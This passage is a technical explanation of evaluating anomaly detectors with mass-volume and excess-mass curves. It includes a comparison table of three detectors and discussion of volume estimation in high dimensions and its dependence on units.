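2. For each α, find the threshold that accepts that share of them.
3. Scatter points uniformly over a box around the data. The share that the detector accepts, multiplied by the volume of the box, estimates the volume of the region.

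Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, show that scores have the lowest possible curve when they rise strictly with the density at almost every point where instances occur. At each α, this curve gives the volume of the minimum volume set. They also show how to draw confidence regions around an estimated curve by resampling from a smoothed version of the data, which helps to judge whether one detector is really tighter than another.

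*On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves* (2015) proposes an alternative. For each price λ per unit of volume, the *excess-mass curve* gives the best balance that the detector can achieve at any threshold:

$$\mathrm{EM}_s(\lambda)=\max_t\;\bigl(P(s(X)\ge t)-\lambda\,\mu\{x : s(x)\ge t\}\bigr).$$

Here a higher curve is better. The table applies both measures to the three detectors, with volume measured between 0 and 10.

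| | Ideal region | Distance to nearest example | Isolation forest | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length needed to accept 50% of instances | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| Length needed to accept 95% | 0.76 | 1.14 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| Length needed to accept 100% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 10 | 3.40 |
| Excess mass at λ = 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Area under the ROC curve, uniform anomalies | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

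All three detectors had a perfect area on the outer anomalies, but their mass-volume curves are very different. The region the forest accepts is as tight as possible until it covers more than about 87% of instances, at which point it expands to include the whole gap at once. The region accepted using distance from the mean is loose at every setting.

The forest's figure of 10 in the third row is the length of the range we chose. For normally distributed instances, even the ideal volume grows without limit as α approaches 100%. The excess-mass curve avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1 and its volume penalty rules out regions that are too large.

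The last row uses anomalies spread evenly between 0 and 10. Each has probability MV(α)/10 of falling inside the region accepted at share α, so the area under the ROC curve is 1 minus the average of MV(α)/10 over all α. *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?* (2016) points out that the common practice of testing on uniform artificial outliers is equivalent to using mass-volume curves. It warns that such tests often use far too few points to estimate a volume, which makes the results look too good.

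With many features, estimating a region's volume from random points can take an impractical number of points. If we scatter 100,000 points over a 20-dimensional cube, the chance that even one lands in the ball that touches every face is about 1 in 400. The estimated volume will almost always be zero, both for this ball and for one with half the radius and about a millionth of the volume. To get about 100 points inside the larger ball, we would need around 4 billion. We can instead compute the curves on small random subsets of the features and average them, but this can miss a region that is too loose only when many features are considered together.

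Both curves also depend on how we measure volume. If one engineer records a pump's speed as seconds per stroke and another as strokes per second, they may disagree about which detector is tighter. Davenport and colleagues' results on the heart data also showed that a small volume does not guarantee few false acceptances.
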